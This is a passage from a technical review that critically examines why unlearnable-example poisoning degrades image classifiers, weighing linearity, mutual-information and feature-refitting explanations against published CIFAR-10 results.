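A more basic objection is that an exactly linear classifier can be either easy or hard to fool with FGSM. Take two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and a classifier that outputs the sign of $w\cdot x$. The loss falls as $y\,w\cdot x$ rises, so FGSM subtracts $\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ from the image. Each colour value then lowers the margin by $\varepsilon$ times the size of its weight, and the new margin is

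$$y\,w\cdot x'=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

The classifier is still right if this is positive, which means that

$$\frac{y\,w\cdot x}{\sum_i|w_i|}>\varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the normalised margin, the size of the smallest uniform change that brings the image to the decision boundary. Suppose it is 0.05 for every image with one linear classifier and 0.01 for every image with another. An FGSM step of 8/255, about 0.031, reduces the first classifier's margin to 0.019, so it makes no mistakes, and the second's to −0.021, so it gets every image wrong. With a step of 1/255, about 0.004, neither makes a mistake. Both classifiers are perfectly linear, so the difference in their FGSM losses comes only from the margins.

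Goodfellow and colleagues argue that linearity can make a network vulnerable. This does not imply that a vulnerable network must be linear, or that the more vulnerable of two networks is more linear.

Small margins have a simpler explanation in networks trained on unlearnable data. A network that learns to tell classes apart by faint patterns learns to change its answer when the image changes slightly. For a linear classifier, a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon = 8/255$ can add at most 8/255 to the normalised margin, because even the best-aligned perturbation, $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, adds $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ before the margin is divided by $\sum_i|w_i|$.

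That would make it vulnerable whether its rule is linear or not. Autoregressive noise, which requires a nonlinear rule, is just as faint and causes some of the largest FGSM losses in the table. However, this explanation does not predict the exact order of the methods. Targeted adversarial poisoning has the largest extra loss at 50%, yet fully poisoned networks mostly ignore its perturbations when they are moved.

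### Networks trained to be locally linear

Research on adversarial robustness has found that training a network to be locally linear makes it more robust, the opposite of what we would expect if more linear networks were easier to fool. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss as a function of the input image. They used the Hessian, the 3,072 by 3,072 matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues are all zero if the loss is exactly linear. They trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10 and then for 20 more passes on adversarial examples, which greatly reduced the curvature of the loss around 100 test images.

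The network also became more robust to FGSM. The original network correctly classified 38.0% of images attacked with a step of 4/255, and the adjusted network 61.0%. The network with the lower curvature would count as less linear by Liu and colleagues' measure.

To test whether lower curvature was only a side effect of adversarial training, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without adversarial examples and instead penalised changes in the loss gradient over short distances. A ResNet-18 trained this way classified 36.3% of images correctly under a 20-step attack at 8/255, compared with 0.0% for a normally trained one. Its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 81.2% compared with 94.9%.

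They also derived bounds for a loss that is quadratic near the image. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise before the classifier makes a mistake, $g$ the gradient of the loss and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The shortest change that fools the classifier then has a length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

For $c=1$ and $\|g\|=1$, this length approaches 1 as the curvature goes to zero, and a curvature of 4 halves it. Doubling the gradient of a loss with no curvature also halves it. An attack could therefore succeed with a smaller change because the loss is steeper or because it is more curved, and which one cannot be inferred from the success alone.

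Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, separate the two contributions directly. Their measure of nonlinearity is the largest error that the linear approximation of the loss makes within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|.$$

For any change $\delta$ within the budget, it follows that

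$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\le|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

The first term on the right is the change that the slope predicts, and the second is the departure from linearity. If a network's loss is steep and perfectly linear, the first term is large and the second is zero. FGSM would do a lot of damage to such a network because of the steep slope.

Qin and colleagues used both terms as a training penalty. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained with this penalty reached 86.83% accuracy on clean images and 51.13% under their strongest attack at 8/255. The same network reached 85.11% and 48.79% with their own adversarial training. Because the penalty also makes the loss less steep, linearity may not explain all of the improvement. But they also argue, from an approximate bound and from their experiments, that penalising $\gamma$ alone is enough to lower the adversarial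 loss.

These results are consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' observation that many small changes add up in a linear model. The total effect of those changes depends on how steep the function is. Curvature can help an attacker who takes many steps, but it can weaken FGSM, which relies on the gradient at a single point.

FGSM could therefore help compare the linearity of two networks that are equally vulnerable to the strongest attacks. The one that loses more accuracy to FGSM's single step is probably closer to linear. The comparison by Liu and colleagues includes no stronger attack, so it does not show whether their networks were equally vulnerable.

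### The Jacobian and the parameter gradients

In a related measurement on a fully poisoned network, Liu and colleagues calculated the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the ten outputs with respect to the 3,072 input values, for each of the 10,000 clean test images. Its singular values measure how strongly the outputs respond to small input changes in ten different directions. The largest averaged 69.03 for a ResNet-18 trained on clean data and 72.76 for one trained on PIL data. The smallest was higher too, averaging 0.799 with PIL data compared with 0.334 with clean data.

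This measures sensitivity, as Liu and colleagues say, and is not evidence of linearity. A linear model with outputs $Wx$ has the Jacobian $W$ at every image, and doubling $W$ doubles all the singular values without making the model more linear. If a network were close to linear, its Jacobian would stay nearly the same from one image to the next, but averaging the singular values over the test set removes this information. The largest singular value also rises by only about 5%, although the smallest more than doubles.

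Liu and colleagues also compared the parameter gradients of different clean training images in the same class. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.10 and 0.20 in the clean-trained network and between 0.27 and 0.73 in fully poisoned networks. Autoregressive noise gave the highest values in most classes. They conclude that poisoned networks capture less diverse information from individual images.

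A simpler explanation is possible. The clean-trained network has already fitted these images, so its small gradients probably reflect the peculiarities of each picture. A poisoned network gets most of the same images wrong, and many cat images may need much the same correction, a higher score for "cat". Comparing images on which both networks have a similar loss would help distinguish the two explanations.

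### Linear in the input or linear in the weights

Deep learning researchers also use "linearisation" for something else. In so-called lazy training, the parameters move so little from their starting values $\theta_0$ that a linear approximation describes the whole run:

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x).$$

This function is linear in the parameters, but it can be highly nonlinear in the image. Neural tangent generalisation attacks rely on this approximation. Liu and colleagues' hypothesis is about linearity in the image, so evidence for one kind of linearity is not evidence for the other.

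George, Lajoie and Baratin studied how lazy training affects shortcuts in *Lazy vs hasty* (2022). They multiplied the change in a network's output since the start of training by a factor $\alpha$ and divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$. At $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary training, while at $\alpha=100$ the parameters barely need to move. To check that training was lazy, they tracked how many ReLU units kept their initial on or off state. They also tracked how similar two matrices stayed to their initial values, one comparing the network's features across images and the other comparing its parameter gradients across images.

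George and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 to recognise blond people in 20,000 photographs of celebrities. In this collection 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can use a person's sex as a shortcut. Early in training, the lazy network relied on this shortcut less than the ordinary one did at equal accuracy on the photographs that fit the pattern. A second experiment, with water birds usually photographed against water, gave the same result. The difference largely disappeared later in training.

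A simplified regression model, which George and colleagues solved exactly, suggests a reason. If all directions in the data start with equal weights, lazy training learns each one at a speed proportional to its variance, $\mu$. In ordinary training from small weights, the speed is roughly proportional to $\sqrt\mu$ times the direction's agreement with the labels.

Suppose a faint perturbation has variance 1 and agreement 4, and a feature of the picture has variance 16 and agreement 0.5. In lazy training, the model learns the picture feature 16 times as fast as the perturbation. In ordinary training, the speeds are proportional to 4 for the perturbation and 2 for the picture feature, so the model learns the perturbation twice as fast.

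Becoming more linear in their weights would therefore not obviously make poisoned networks depend more on a shortcut, and could make them depend on it less. The comparison with unlearnable data is loose, though, because some images in these datasets contradict the shortcut, as in the experiment with coloured digits.

### Better tests of linearity

The error $\gamma$ measures linearity more directly than FGSM accuracy does. It also doesn't require the network to classify clean images correctly, so it could work on fully poisoned networks. But applying it to the loss, as Qin and colleagues did for robustness, would be misleading here because cross-entropy is itself curved.

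A linear approximation of the loss can have a large error even when the classifier is exactly linear. If an attack lowers the margin of a linear two-class classifier from 5 to −5, the logistic loss rises by 5, but the gradient at the starting point gives a predicted rise of only 0.07, an error of 4.93. Measuring the error on the class scores instead avoids this problem. The error should also be divided by the size of the change in the scores, because otherwise doubling all the weights would double it.

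The test must also use changes of a realistic size. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that a network with ReLU units is made of linear pieces, so the second derivatives of its scores are zero almost everywhere. Any such network would look linear in a test confined to an extremely small region.

The gap between one-step and many-step attacks is easier to measure. On a linear two-class classifier, FGSM is the best possible attack within the budget, so extra steps don't improve it. The normally trained ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues classified 38.0% of images correctly under FGSM and 0.2% under a 20-step attack, a gap of 37.8 points. The gap was 4.1 points for the network with lower curvature.

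The step size must be small enough that the two attacks don't both reduce accuracy to zero, because the gap between them would then vanish even if the network were not linear. Researchers could test a fully poisoned network on new perturbed images, which it classifies well, but the attack might then mostly erase the poisoning perturbation.

Both measures are local. A network can be nearly linear around each image while computing a very different function from one image to the next. One can test linearity over the whole dataset by measuring how well a linear classifier predicts the network's outputs. Kalimeris and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study the early stages of ordinary training.

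No published study seems to have measured the error of the linear approximation or the gap between attacks in networks trained on unlearnable data. The closest evidence on the comparison with a linear classifier is Zhu, Yu and Gao's small experiment on linearly separable data.

A fuller test would have to compare the deep network with a linear model on clean images. On images with error-minimising noise, for example, both models predict nearly every label correctly, so they agree whatever rule the deep network uses. Agreement on clean images would be better evidence of how linear the network is, but it would need correcting for any bias towards particular classes. Liu and colleagues found that a network trained on PIL data assigns most clean images to a few classes, such as cars, birds and trucks. A linear model could match many of those predictions just by favouring the same classes.

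## Measuring lost information and the effect of network depth

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu et al., International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) reports that a linear model trained on unlearnable data can outperform a deep network trained on the same data. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, the linear model reached 32.09% clean test accuracy, compared with 39.13% after training on clean images, while a ResNet-18 fell from 94.45% to 24.17%. If unlearnable data did their damage by making deep networks behave like linear ones, the linear model should have done no better than the ResNet-18.

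A different proposed cause is that, in a poisoned network, the features of a clean image carry little information about the features of its perturbed version. The last layer has only learned to use the features of perturbed images, so it fails when clean images produce unrelated features.

### Mutual information and its sliced estimate

Let $Z$ be the features that a trained network computes from a clean image, and $Z'$ the features it computes from the perturbed version. Their mutual information is

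$$I(Z;Z')=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Z,Z')}{p(Z)\,p(Z')}\right].$$

The ratio compares how often a pair of feature values occurs with how often it would occur if the features were independent. Independent features have zero mutual information. If each feature determines which of ten equally common classes an image belongs to, and the features share no other information, their mutual information is $\log 10\approx 2.30$.

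A ResNet-18 has 512 features, and estimating mutual information in so many dimensions would take far more images than CIFAR-10 contains. Zhu and colleagues therefore use sliced mutual information. They draw two random directions $\theta$ and $\varphi$, reduce each set of features to a single number by projecting it onto one of them, and estimate the mutual information of the two numbers. Averaging over many pairs of directions gives

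$$SI(Z;Z')=\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\varphi}\big[I(\theta^{\top}Z;\,\varphi^{\top}Z')\big].$$

They use 2,000 slices and sort the projected values into 100 bins. They also make a separate estimate for each class and average the ten results.

This last step changes what the estimate measures. If both sets of features determine the class $Y$, then

$$I(Z;Z')=H(Y)+I(Z;Z'\mid Y),$$

where $H(Y)$, the entropy of the label, is 2.30 for CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues' derivation leaves out $H(Y)$, so their estimate covers only the information that the features share within a class. Suppose a network maps every picture of a cat, clean or perturbed, to one point, and every picture of a dog to another. Nothing then varies within a class, so the estimate would be zero, but the network could classify every clean image correctly. Low information within classes therefore does not imply low accuracy.

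### Results for nine methods

The table gives Zhu and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ordered by estimated mutual information. It includes three methods not yet described in this report. Transferable unlearnable examples use a surrogate model trained without labels. The game-theoretic method treats the data owner and the trainer as players in a game where the owner moves first. Stable error-minimising noise is designed to withstand adversarial training.

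| Training data | Mutual information | Clean test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.7122 | 94.45 |
| Random noise | 0.6747 | 94.11 |
| Error-minimising noise | 0.6400 | 24.17 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 0.6290 | 22.94 |
| Neural tangent attack | 0.6126 | 23.11 |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 0.6094 | 11.25 |
| Game-theoretic method | 0.5895 | 12.04 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 0.5871 | 11.21 |
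| Stable error-minimising noise | 0.5747 | 14.78 |
| Autoregressive noise | 0.5622 | 17.41 |
| MI-UE | 0.4969 | 9.95 |

All nine methods lower the estimate more than random noise does. Zhu and colleagues' own method, MI-UE (mutual information unlearnable examples), gives the lowest estimate and the lowest accuracy.

The reported rank correlation between the loss of information and the loss of accuracy is 0.78, but the published values reproduce this figure only if random noise is counted as a tenth method. The nine unlearnable datasets alone give 0.70. This is the fairer figure to compare with the correlations of 0.03 and 0.28 for linear separability, which also exclude random noise, and it is still much higher. Without MI-UE, which was designed with this measure in mind, the correlation is 0.57, which could easily be due to chance with only eight methods.

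The exceptions are large. Autoregressive noise has the second-lowest mutual information but leaves accuracy at 17.41%. Transferable unlearnable examples preserve more information (0.6094 compared with 0.5622) but reduce accuracy further, to 11.25%. Information alone also does not easily explain the difference between random and error-minimising noise. Between clean images and random noise, accuracy falls by a third of a point. Between random and error-minimising noise, it falls by 70 points, although the information estimate falls by only 0.035, slightly less than in the first case. A threshold could produce such a sharp drop, but the theory does not predict one.

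### The covariance bound

Mutual information is difficult to minimise directly, so Zhu and colleagues derived an upper bound that depends on how widely the perturbed features of each class are spread. The derivation starts from

$$I(Z;Z'\mid Y)=H(Z'\mid Y)-H(Z'\mid Z,Y).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about an image's perturbed features when only its class is known. The second is the uncertainty that remains once its clean features are known too. For a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma_Y$ in $d$ dimensions, the first term has an exact formula. If the features of each class are only approximately normal, at a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most $\eta$, an error term has to be added. In the form that the proof supports, the bound is

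$$I(Z;Z'\mid Y)\le\frac d2\log(2\pi e)+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_Y\log\det\Sigma_Y-H(Z'\mid Z,Y)+\mathbb{E}_Y\,C_Y\sqrt{\eta},$$

where $C_Y$ depends on the largest and smallest densities of the features. (The theorem as printed adds the conditional entropy, but the proof subtracts it.) The determinant of $\Sigma_Y$ is small when the features of a class are tightly clustered.

Zhu and colleagues treat the conditional entropy as a constant because it depends only on the perturbation method and the training algorithm. They conclude that tighter clusters mean less mutual information. But the data owner chooses the perturbations, and different perturbations produce a different network, so the conditional entropy can change as well.

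Smaller covariance reduces the mutual information only if the noise does not shrink with it. For example, suppose that there is one feature, that within a class $Z$ is normal with variance 1, and that $Z'$ is $Z$ plus independent normal noise with variance 1. The mutual information is $\tfrac12\log 2\approx 0.35$. If the network divides all its features by ten, the variance of $Z'$ falls from 2 to 0.02, but the mutual information is still 0.35, because the entropy of $Z'$ and its conditional entropy given $Z$ fall by the same amount.

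A second theorem connects mutual information with errors on clean images. Writing $R_{\text{clean}}$ and $R_{\text{pert}}$ for the expected error on clean and perturbed images, Zhu and colleagues derive, under further assumptions about normal distributions,

$$R_{\text{clean}}\le R_{\text{pert}}-4\,I(Z;Z')+4\,H(Y)+\tfrac12\,D,$$

where $D$ is a measure of how far apart the two distributions of features are. Less mutual information raises the right-hand side. This permits a larger error on clean images but does not force one, so the theorem cannot show that lost information causes the failure.

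The bound is also loose at realistic values. For CIFAR-10, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2. If the estimates in the table were the true values, the right-hand side would be at least 6.3 for clean training and 7.2 for MI-UE. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound would hold in both cases whatever the network did.

### How MI-UE works

MI-UE alternates between two steps, much as error-minimising noise does. It trains a ResNet-18 surrogate on the perturbed images with the usual cross-entropy loss, then improves the perturbations with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The loss for the perturbations is different. With $z'_j$ for the features of perturbed image $j$, scaled so that their products measure cosine similarity, its main term is

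$$\log\left(1+\frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k\ne y_j}\exp(z'_j\cdot z'_k/\tau)}{\sum_{k:\,y_k=y_j}\exp(z'_j\cdot z'_k/\tau)}\right),$$

where the sums run over the images in a batch and $\tau$ is 0.1. The term is small when an image's features point in the same direction as those of its own class and in a different direction from those of other classes. In a batch of 512 images, about 51 share a class. If all 512 had the same features, the term would be about 2.3. If features matched within classes and were perpendicular between them, it would be about 0.0004. A second term, with a weight of 0.1, penalises the distances between features.

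With the standard perturbation budget, ResNet-18's accuracy was 9.95% on CIFAR-10, 1.17% on CIFAR-100 and 1.03% on the 100-class subset of ImageNet, all close to random guessing. With half the budget, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 10.49%. Generating the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took about 3.6 hours, roughly one and a half times as long as generating error-minimising noise.

These results support the information account less strongly than they seem to, because the loss does not include clean images. MI-UE makes the surrogate represent perturbed images of the same class similarly and those of different classes differently. This effectively encodes the label in the perturbation, as a shortcut does. A linear model can fit 99.89% of MI-UE's perturbations and 99.91% of the perturbed images, so MI-UE creates a linear shortcut as clearly as any older method. The shortcut explanation would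 therefore have predicted MI-UE's success just as well.

Removing the distance term left accuracy practically unchanged at 10.09%, while removing the similarity term raised it to 51.65%. Increasing the weight of the distance term to 10 also weakened the method, with accuracy rising to 45.90%. Yet pulling features closer together is the most direct way to reduce their covariance.

Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because normalisation layers rescale a network's features and can undo any shrinking. The other difference is that the distance term does not distinguish between classes. Liu and colleagues found something similar in their experiments with PIL, where hiding the image's content had almost no effect unless the perturbation also encoded the label.

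### Adding an information penalty

Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing cause and effect by modifying existing methods. While generating the perturbations, they trained an additional small network to estimate the mutual information between clean and perturbed features. They optimised the perturbations both to lower this estimate and to meet each method's original objective.

For error-minimising noise, the penalty reduced the sliced estimate from 0.6400 to 0.5336 and clean accuracy from 24.17% to 15.62%. For adversarial poisoning, it reduced the estimate from 0.5871 to 0.5183 and accuracy from 11.21% to 10.01%. Repeated runs can differ by several points, so the drop in accuracy is probably real for error-minimising noise but too small to conclude much from for adversarial poisoning.

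This shows that optimising against the information estimate can make a method more damaging, but not that the lost information was responsible, because the penalty also changes the perturbations in other ways. It might make them easier to recognise, or more alike within a class. A comparison with an unrelated penalty on the features would help to tell these possibilities apart. The modified error-minimising noise still does less damage than ordinary adversarial poisoning, even though it now preserves less information (0.5336 against 0.5871).

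The relation between estimated mutual information and accuracy weakens further when the training procedure changes. Zhu and colleagues also estimated mutual information in networks trained with defences. With ordinary training, error-minimising noise lowered the estimate by 0.0722 and accuracy by 70.28 points. With adversarial training, it lowered the estimate by 0.0731 but accuracy by only 0.53 points. With MI-UE poisoning, a network protected by UER, a defence that relies on strong augmentation, had an estimate of 0.5819 and an accuracy of 67.14%. With adversarial poisoning and no defence, the estimate was slightly higher, but accuracy was only 11.21%.

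Zhu and colleagues see the defence results as further support, because under adversarial training the information loss from most methods approaches the 0.0524 caused by random noise. Compared with that baseline, error-minimising noise causes an additional loss of 0.021 under adversarial training and 0.035 under ordinary training. This difference fits their interpretation, but it is small compared with a change in accuracy from 24% to 85%.

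### Networks of different depths

To test this explanation on different networks, Zhu and colleagues generated perturbations with a ResNet-18 and trained other models on them. The table gives each model's accuracy on clean test data, in per cent. The two-layer and three-layer networks are fully connected, LeNet-5 is an early convolutional network, and ViT-B is a vision transformer.

| Trainer's model | Clean images | Error-minimising | Adversarial poisoning | Autoregressive | MI-UE |
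|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 39.13 | 32.09 | not reported | not reported | 36.60 |
| Two-layer | 56.15 | 32.50 | 55.78 | 56.75 | 17.82 |
| Three-layer | 62.12 | 28.54 | 61.03 | 62.02 | 14.16 |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68 | 26.30 | 31.38 | 73.33 | 10.80 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45 | 24.17 | 11.21 | 17.41 | 9.95 |
| ViT-B | 90.92 | 27.35 | 24.21 | 24.16 | 15.51 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much a network amplifies small changes. A linear model's features are the pixel values, so the limit on a perturbation's size also limits how much information it can remove. Each further layer can enlarge the difference between a clean image and its perturbed version. The four methods they measured lowered the information estimate by 0.037 to 0.038 in the linear model and by 0.072 to 0.215 in a ResNet-18. Random noise lowered the ResNet-18's estimate by about as much as the four methods lowered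 the linear model's.

However, they mostly describe the effect of depth by the drop in accuracy, which exaggerates it. For error-minimising noise, the drop grows from 7 points for the linear model to 70 for ResNet-18. Of those 63 extra points, 55 come from ResNet-18's higher accuracy on clean data and only 8 from its lower accuracy after poisoning.

The models in the table also differ in much more than depth, so the cleanest comparison is between residual networks with 18 to 152 layers, where depth hardly matters. Accuracy fell from 24.17% to 23.32% with error-minimising noise, and from 22.94% to 20.75% with robust error-minimising noise. With MI-UE it stayed at about 10%, although the estimated mutual information fell from 0.4969 to 0.4338. Vision transformers with 12 and 32 layers differed by about 1.5 percentage points with error-minimising noise.

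Poisoning can also damage shallow networks, though how well they resist it depends on the perturbation. MI-UE reduced the two-layer network's accuracy to 17.82%, and the game-theoretic method reduced it to 22.08%.

### What the shallow networks show about shortcuts

The linear model's results strengthen the objection that limited capacity cannot explain the failure. On MI-UE data, an exactly linear model reached 36.60% accuracy, while a ResNet-18 reached 9.95%. For the linearisation account to be correct, the ResNet-18 would have to become a much worse linear model than the one linear training produces.

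The same results seem to conflict with the idea that linear shortcuts work because they are simple. If that were the reason, the simplest model should be the easiest to mislead, but it loses only 7 points to error-minimising noise and 2.5 to MI-UE. This has two possible explanations, both compatible with deep networks using a shortcut.

A linear model adds the perturbation's contribution to the picture's, so small weights on semantic features can still favour the right class, as in the worked example on gradient starvation. A deep network can combine the two nonlinearly, so its response to the picture can depend on whether the perturbation is present.

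Alternatively, the linear model may hardly have used the perturbation. Zhu and colleagues trained with random crops and flips, which shift the perturbation relative to the model's fixed template. They measured linear separability without these augmentations, so the 99% fit does not show that the linear model found the shortcut during ordinary training.

Adversarial poisoning and autoregressive noise have almost no effect on the fully connected networks. This agrees with the earlier fits, where a linear model had difficulty classifying the images perturbed by either method. It also shows that perturbations may not impair a network's training even if a similar network can fit them on their own. Yu and colleagues' two-layer network could fit nearly all of the adversarial perturbations alone, but when the perturbations were added to images, Zhu and colleagues' two-layer network learned from the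 images and reached nearly the same accuracy as on clean data.

A shortcut therefore has to be easy for the particular network that trains on it. Convolution alone does not seem to make autoregressive noise easy to learn, since LeNet-5 is convolutional and still reached 73.33%. The reason may be that the standard LeNet-5 has only six filters in its first layer, fewer than the ten rules that the noise uses, but nobody seems to have tested this.

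### What the information estimates measure

The estimate of 0.7122 for clean training is strange, because without a perturbation the two sets of features should be identical, and a continuous variable has infinite mutual information with itself. The estimate is finite only because the method projects the two sets onto different directions and bins the values.

This problem arose before work on unlearnable data, when researchers used the mutual information between a network's input and its hidden layers to explain why networks generalise. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) recounts the objection by Saxe and colleagues that this quantity is ill-defined for a network without randomness because its true value is infinite. They also found that networks with ReLU units did not show the fall in information during training that earlier work had reported.

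Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that with a finite set of inputs the true mutual information is usually constant. The same reasoning applies to clean and perturbed features. If no two of the 5,000 training images in a class have the same clean features or the same perturbed features, either feature vector identifies its image. The mutual information within the class is then $\log 5000\approx 8.5$, whatever the perturbations are. Any change in the estimate must come from how well the bins separate the features.

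In Goldfeld and colleagues' analysis, binned estimates of information measure clustering. Their example is a single noisy unit with four possible inputs, three from one class and one from the other. While the unit's four outputs are distinct, they carry up to $\log 4\approx 1.39$ nats of information about the input. If training merges the outputs for the three inputs of the same class, only 0.56 nats remain, although the unit now separates the classes perfectly. Goldfeld and colleagues found that ordinary networks also cluster the images of a class as they learn, and they give evidence that losing information and generalising may not be causally related. According to *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Saxe and colleagues had already built a linear network that generalised without this loss.

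These studies compared features with inputs, whereas Zhu and colleagues compare clean features with perturbed ones, but the estimation problem is the same. The covariance bound and MI-UE's loss also concern clustering, so the account has to explain why clustering would harm a poisoned network when it is normal in a healthy one. A plausible answer is that the perturbed images cluster by their perturbations, so clean images fall outside the clusters. But then the harm comes from what the features respond to, and a single number for shared information does not show that.

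Binning also biases the estimates. Using 100 bins for each projection gives 10,000 cells, twice the number of training images in a class. If Zhu and colleagues used all 5,000 images, two independent, normally distributed projections would give an estimate of nearly 0.5 instead of zero. Much of every value in the table could therefore be bias. This bias would not cancel exactly when two datasets are compared, because it depends on how evenly the projected values fill the bins.

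Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other estimators, which use smoothed densities, nearest neighbours and a neural network, and found a similar trend, so the bins alone are unlikely to have produced the result. However, all of these estimators work on slices, so none can reveal an error that slicing introduces.

Slicing can give seriously misleading results. Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, calculated its effect for two normally distributed vectors whose matching coordinates have correlation $\rho$ and whose other coordinates are independent. The true mutual information is

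$$-\frac d2\log(1-\rho^2),$$

which grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. The sliced version never exceeds $3/(d-1)$. With 512 features, that is less than 0.006, because two random directions in a space of that size are almost always close to perpendicular and so pick up unrelated coordinates.

The sliced measure is also higher when information is repeated across coordinates. For ten coordinates with $\rho=0.9$, the true mutual information is 8.3 and the sliced value is about 0.05. Replacing all ten coordinates of each vector with copies of its first removes nine tenths of the shared information, leaving 0.83, but raises the sliced value to 0.83.

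It is unclear how much this distorts Zhu and colleagues' ranking. Estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 suggest that the features of real networks are far from independent. If poisoning makes these features more redundant, slicing would raise the estimate, and the true loss of information could be greater than it appears. If poisoning spreads the same information over more features, the estimate would fall even though no information was lost.

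### Gradients within a class

The similarity of parameter gradients within a class is another way to assess clustering. Liu and colleagues found that it was higher in poisoned networks. Averaged over the ten classes, it was 0.15 for clean training, 0.32 for error-minimising noise and 0.68 for autoregressive noise.

Of the five methods that both papers studied, error-minimising noise has the highest estimated mutual information and the lowest gradient similarity, while autoregressive noise has the lowest mutual information and the highest gradient similarity. Robust error-minimising noise breaks this inverse pattern because it ranks second-highest on both measures, and five methods are too few to establish a relation. Gradient similarity is also a poor predictor of the damage to accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, PIL had an average gradient similarity of 0.37 and reduced accuracy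 to 12.87%, while robust error-minimising noise had an average of 0.44 and reduced it to 23.24%.

Liu and colleagues' reading of the higher similarity, as a loss of diversity, would agree with the information account. The alternative is that the images need similar corrections, and for the last layer the two sources can be separated. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the last layer's weights is the product of the image's features $z$ and its error $e$, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. For two images $i$ and $j$, the similarity is therefore

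$$\cos(e_i,e_j)\times\cos(z_i,z_j).$$

Suppose the network wrongly gives some probability to "dog" for one cat image and to "frog" for another, so that the first factor is 0.5. If the network instead confuses both cats with dogs, the factor is 1, and the gradients become twice as similar without any change in the features. Shared mistakes like this must be common under PIL, because the network strongly favours a few classes. Measuring the similarity of the features separately would show whether they have also become less diverse.

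## Which features poisoned networks contain, and when they learn them

Tightly clustered features can still be good enough to recognise pictures, so estimates of clustering or shared information cannot show whether a poisoned network has learned anything useful. Deep feature reweighting tests this more directly by freezing the features and fitting a new last layer on a few clean images. If the new layer classifies clean test images well, the features contain information about the pictures that the old layer did not use properly.

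Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* to study natural shortcuts. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell water birds from land birds, using photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. On the worst combination of bird and background, the network classified only 38.4% of test images correctly. When plain grey replaced the backgrounds, it correctly classified 94% of the type of bird it recognised less well, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network could recognise birds by their own features, but the background overrode those features. However, it had started from weights trained on ImageNet, so it may have contained those features from the beginning.

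Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a second picture. When the digit always matched the label, the networks again relied on it entirely, but refitting the last layer still gave high accuracy if the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing. When the second picture was a car or truck from CIFAR-10, refitting gave high accuracy only if the simple digit sometimes contradicted the label. An unlearnable dataset resembles the CIFAR-10 case in which the digit always matched, because its perturbations always match the label and its pictures are complex. The success of refitting with natural shortcuts therefore gives little reason to expect it to work on unlearnable datasets.

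### Refitting the last layer of poisoned networks

In a 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of eleven unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs (passes through the data), saving the network after every epoch. They then used each saved network to compute 512 features for each of 5,000 clean training images, rescaled each feature to mean zero and variance one, and fitted a new last layer by logistic regression.

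For comparison, the same test on an untrained network with random weights gave 35.97% accuracy, because even random features carry some information about the image, and a linear classifier can combine all 512 of them. Only accuracy above this level is evidence that training produced useful features.

The table gives the best clean test accuracy among the 60 saved networks, next to the accuracy of the fully trained network with its original last layer. All values are percentages. In four-region noise, each class has its own pattern of four coloured squares.

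| Training data | Original last layer | Best refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 7.96 | 69.99 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 10.03 | 66.79 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77 | 58.73 |
| Neural tangent attack | 40.78 | 57.12 |
| Four-region noise, class-wise | 10.32 | 48.09 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15.35 | 47.70 |
| Synthetic linear noise | 25.75 | 43.31 |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 26.86 | 41.02 |
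| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 24.56 | 39.56 |
| One-pixel shortcut with error-minimising noise | 20.11 | 38.98 |
| No training (random weights) | | 35.97 |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 14.49 | 34.09 |

Ordinary clean accuracy is almost useless for judging a poisoned network's features. Adversarial poisoning results in the lowest accuracy of all but the best features. Sample-wise error-minimising noise leaves accuracy three times as high, but the features are barely better than random ones. Their 3.59-point gain is also slightly inflated, because it comes from the best of 60 attempts.

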